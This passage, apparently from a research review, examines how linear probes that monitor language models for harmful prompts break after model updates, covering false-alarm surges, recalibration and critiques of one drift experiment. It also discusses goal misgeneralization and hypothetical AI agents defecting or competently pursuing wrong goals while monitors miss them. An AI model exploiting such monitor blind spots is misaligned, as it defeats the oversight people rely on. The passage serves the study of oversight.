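| OLMo-2-7B, base model to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 times | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 times | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Mistral-7B chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 times | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

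In the first row, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The 17 is a little higher than the ratio of these two rates because it is an average of ratios. If the scores were normally distributed and only their mean changed, benign scores rose by about 1.3 standard deviations and harmful scores by about 1.1. In the last row, both sets of scores fell by about one standard deviation.

If the probe's default score was below its threshold, the increases are not reversion to that default. We would expect it to be below, since only 1% of benign prompts reach the threshold. The scores also stopped well short of an extreme. The decrease in the last row is harder to interpret, because a general downward shift and shrinkage toward the default would both reduce the alarms.

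To find out what had changed, Shire and Kim took each benign prompt's old score $s$ and replaced it with

$$\mu_1+(s-\mu_0)\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0},$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of benign scores before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ those after it. For the later group of updates, this gave the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 cases, and a change in the mean alone did so in 73%. Many of these cases hardly changed, which makes them easy. Among the 22 that did change, the figures were 77% and 41%. The formula uses scores from after the update, so it explains the change and doesn't forecast it.

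A long shift in activations can push benign inputs past a probe's threshold even if it is almost perpendicular to the probe's direction, $w$. Brief fine-tuning on safety data moved benign activations by 51 units, at a cosine of only 0.04 with $w$, which is still about 2 units along $w$. General instruction data moved them by 29 units, but the cosine was close to zero, so they moved only 0.04 units along $w$. At the worst layer, false alarms were 21 times the target after the safety training and 1.6 times after the general training. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves benign prompts toward what the probe classifies as harmful. This explanation is plausible but not established, because there was only one training run for each dataset and length of training.

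Eight of the ten increases came from the earlier group of nine combinations, which covered seven updates, six of which turned a base model into a chat model. The two groups also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the difference. The direction of failure also depended on the method. When Shire and Kim read the activation of the last token instead of the average over the user's message, and chose the layer again, none of the nine later updates at least doubled the false alarms. Two updates that had previously at least doubled them or kept them steady now made the probe raise too few alarms.

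Across 156 combinations of layer and update, a rule based on AUROC caught only 2% of the damaged cases. Comparing how many stored benign prompts passed the old threshold before and after the update caught 94%, but wrongly raised a warning in 11% of the undamaged cases. Choosing a new threshold on about 1,000 stored benign prompts brought false alarms back to the target without any new labels, but it didn't always restore detection. In the Mistral example, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts with the new threshold, compared with 40% before the update.

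Shire and Kim also found almost no loss of ranking from their own fine-tuned models. Duan often did find a loss, and Shire and Kim can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that Duan read a single token and tested the same six layers in each model, while Shire and Kim averaged over tokens and chose the layer where the probe worked best. Averaging may cancel some of the changes an update causes.

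### A collapse under artificial drift

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report a much larger failure. They trained linear classifiers to recognize toxic comments from the embeddings of two small Qwen models, with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments. They then simulated model updates by adding random noise to each embedding and rescaling it to length 1. AUROC fell from 0.85 to about 0.50, while average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Confidence was above 0.8 in 72% of errors.

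A balanced classifier that had reverted to the average would have a confidence of about 0.5. These scores instead scattered in both directions, with many logits far from zero, because noise $\varepsilon$ in the embedding adds $w\cdot\varepsilon$ to the logit. An operator who watched only the average confidence might not notice that the verdicts had become random.

The result is weak evidence about real updates, because the added noise was much larger than Sahoo and colleagues describe. They equate a standard deviation of 0.02 with a turn of about 1 degree, but they add the noise separately to each of 896 coordinates. Its total length is therefore about $0.02\sqrt{896}\approx0.6$, which turns an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees.

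Their explanation of the collapse doesn't work either. They estimate that the squared signal is 2.79 times the variance of the noise, so the signal would be 1.67 times the noise's standard deviation. Noise that size would change a logit's sign only about 5% of the time. The classifier's preparation step may explain part of the difference, because it divides each coordinate by its normal spread, which amplifies noise in coordinates that hardly vary.

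That can't explain why AUROC again fell to around 0.5 when they moved all embeddings by the same small amount in the same direction. Such a shift adds the same constant to every logit, and the rescaling afterwards changes little, so the ranking should have stayed almost intact, as it did for Shire and Kim. The drop suggests an error in the experiment or a step that the paper doesn't describe.

### Whether the monitor fails before the model

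A monitor that raises no alarm does less harm if the model it monitors has also stopped working. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has given a reason to hope for this. Gradient descent makes a model capable by improving the parts that affect its performance in training, so a part that never does anything in training can't become intelligent. A failure that requires intelligence must therefore use parts that were active in training.

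The forum discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* turns this into a stronger conjecture, that an agent too far from its training data to behave as intended won't act intelligently either. If so, failures far from the training data would be clumsy. They could still be serious, as when a confused robot knocks somebody over, but the model wouldn't be skilfully pursuing a harmful goal while its monitor raised no alarm.

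Christiano's argument doesn't establish that much. In the passage quoted in the discussion, he expects that a harmful failure would involve a part of the model that also runs in training, "just under different conditions that cause it to behave badly." The discussion's example is an agent that fights in an army and, in an unfamiliar situation, defects with its skills intact. One participant points out in reply that a model's skills and its good behavior depend on different learned abstractions, and nothing guarantees that both will hold up equally well far from the training data.

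Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralization*. The system competently pursues a goal that led to good results in training but leads to bad ones in a new situation. This can happen even when the developers specified the right goal. For example, a delivery robot trained only in buildings where every parcel goes to reception may learn to find reception rather than read the address. In a hospital, it would then navigate skilfully past patients and staff and deliver urgent medicine to the wrong place.

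A monitor and its model also have different training data, so an input can be far from one and close to the other. Shire and Kim trained each probe on 3,200 prompts, far less data than a language model is trained on. Google DeepMind's averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks in prompts of 900,000 tokens, which were far from its training data. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model whose activations the probe read, missed only 6% when asked directly. After model updates, Duan's new probes found information in the activations that his old ones could no longer read. In all of these cases, the monitor failed while the model could still detect the danger.

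This order isn't inevitable. On the high-stakes datasets, Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.929 when asked directly, barely above the probe's 0.916. None of these tests measured whether the model would have acted harmfully and competently on the inputs that its monitor missed, so they show only that the dangerous combination is possible.

The order greatly affects risk estimates. Suppose that 1% of inputs are unfamiliar. The model acts harmfully on 1% of familiar inputs and 20% of unfamiliar ones, and the monitor misses 10% of harmful actions on familiar inputs and 90% on unfamiliar ones. If a developer averages each rate, weighted by how common each kind of input is, and multiplies the two averages, they will expect 0.13% of inputs to lead to undetected harm. The true figure is 0.28%, because the model and the monitor both fail more often on unfamiliar inputs. If the model were too confused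 to do anything harmful on unfamiliar inputs, the true figure would be 0.10%.

A monitor that raises too many alarms before the model fails can serve as an early warning, much as robots can stop when the members of an ensemble disagree, but it also interrupts harmless work. If a probe flags 15% of benign prompts after an update, its operators may ignore it or raise the threshold too far.

One participant in the forum discussion proposes shutting a robot down whenever a separate network can't compress the robot's camera images well. This might happen if a factory robot opened an outside door and saw the sky. Another participant replies that a new AI-controlled machine on the factory floor might look ordinary enough to pass this test and still lead the robot to pursue the wrong goal. The shutdown rule would then fail on the same input as the robot.

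Probes have a similar weakness because they depend on what the model represents. If a model has no internal feature for a new kind of danger, a probe on its activations can't detect it, and a second monitor that reads the same activations may miss it too. A monitor that reads the text with a different model doesn't depend on the first model's features, but it may have learned from similar data and have the same gaps.
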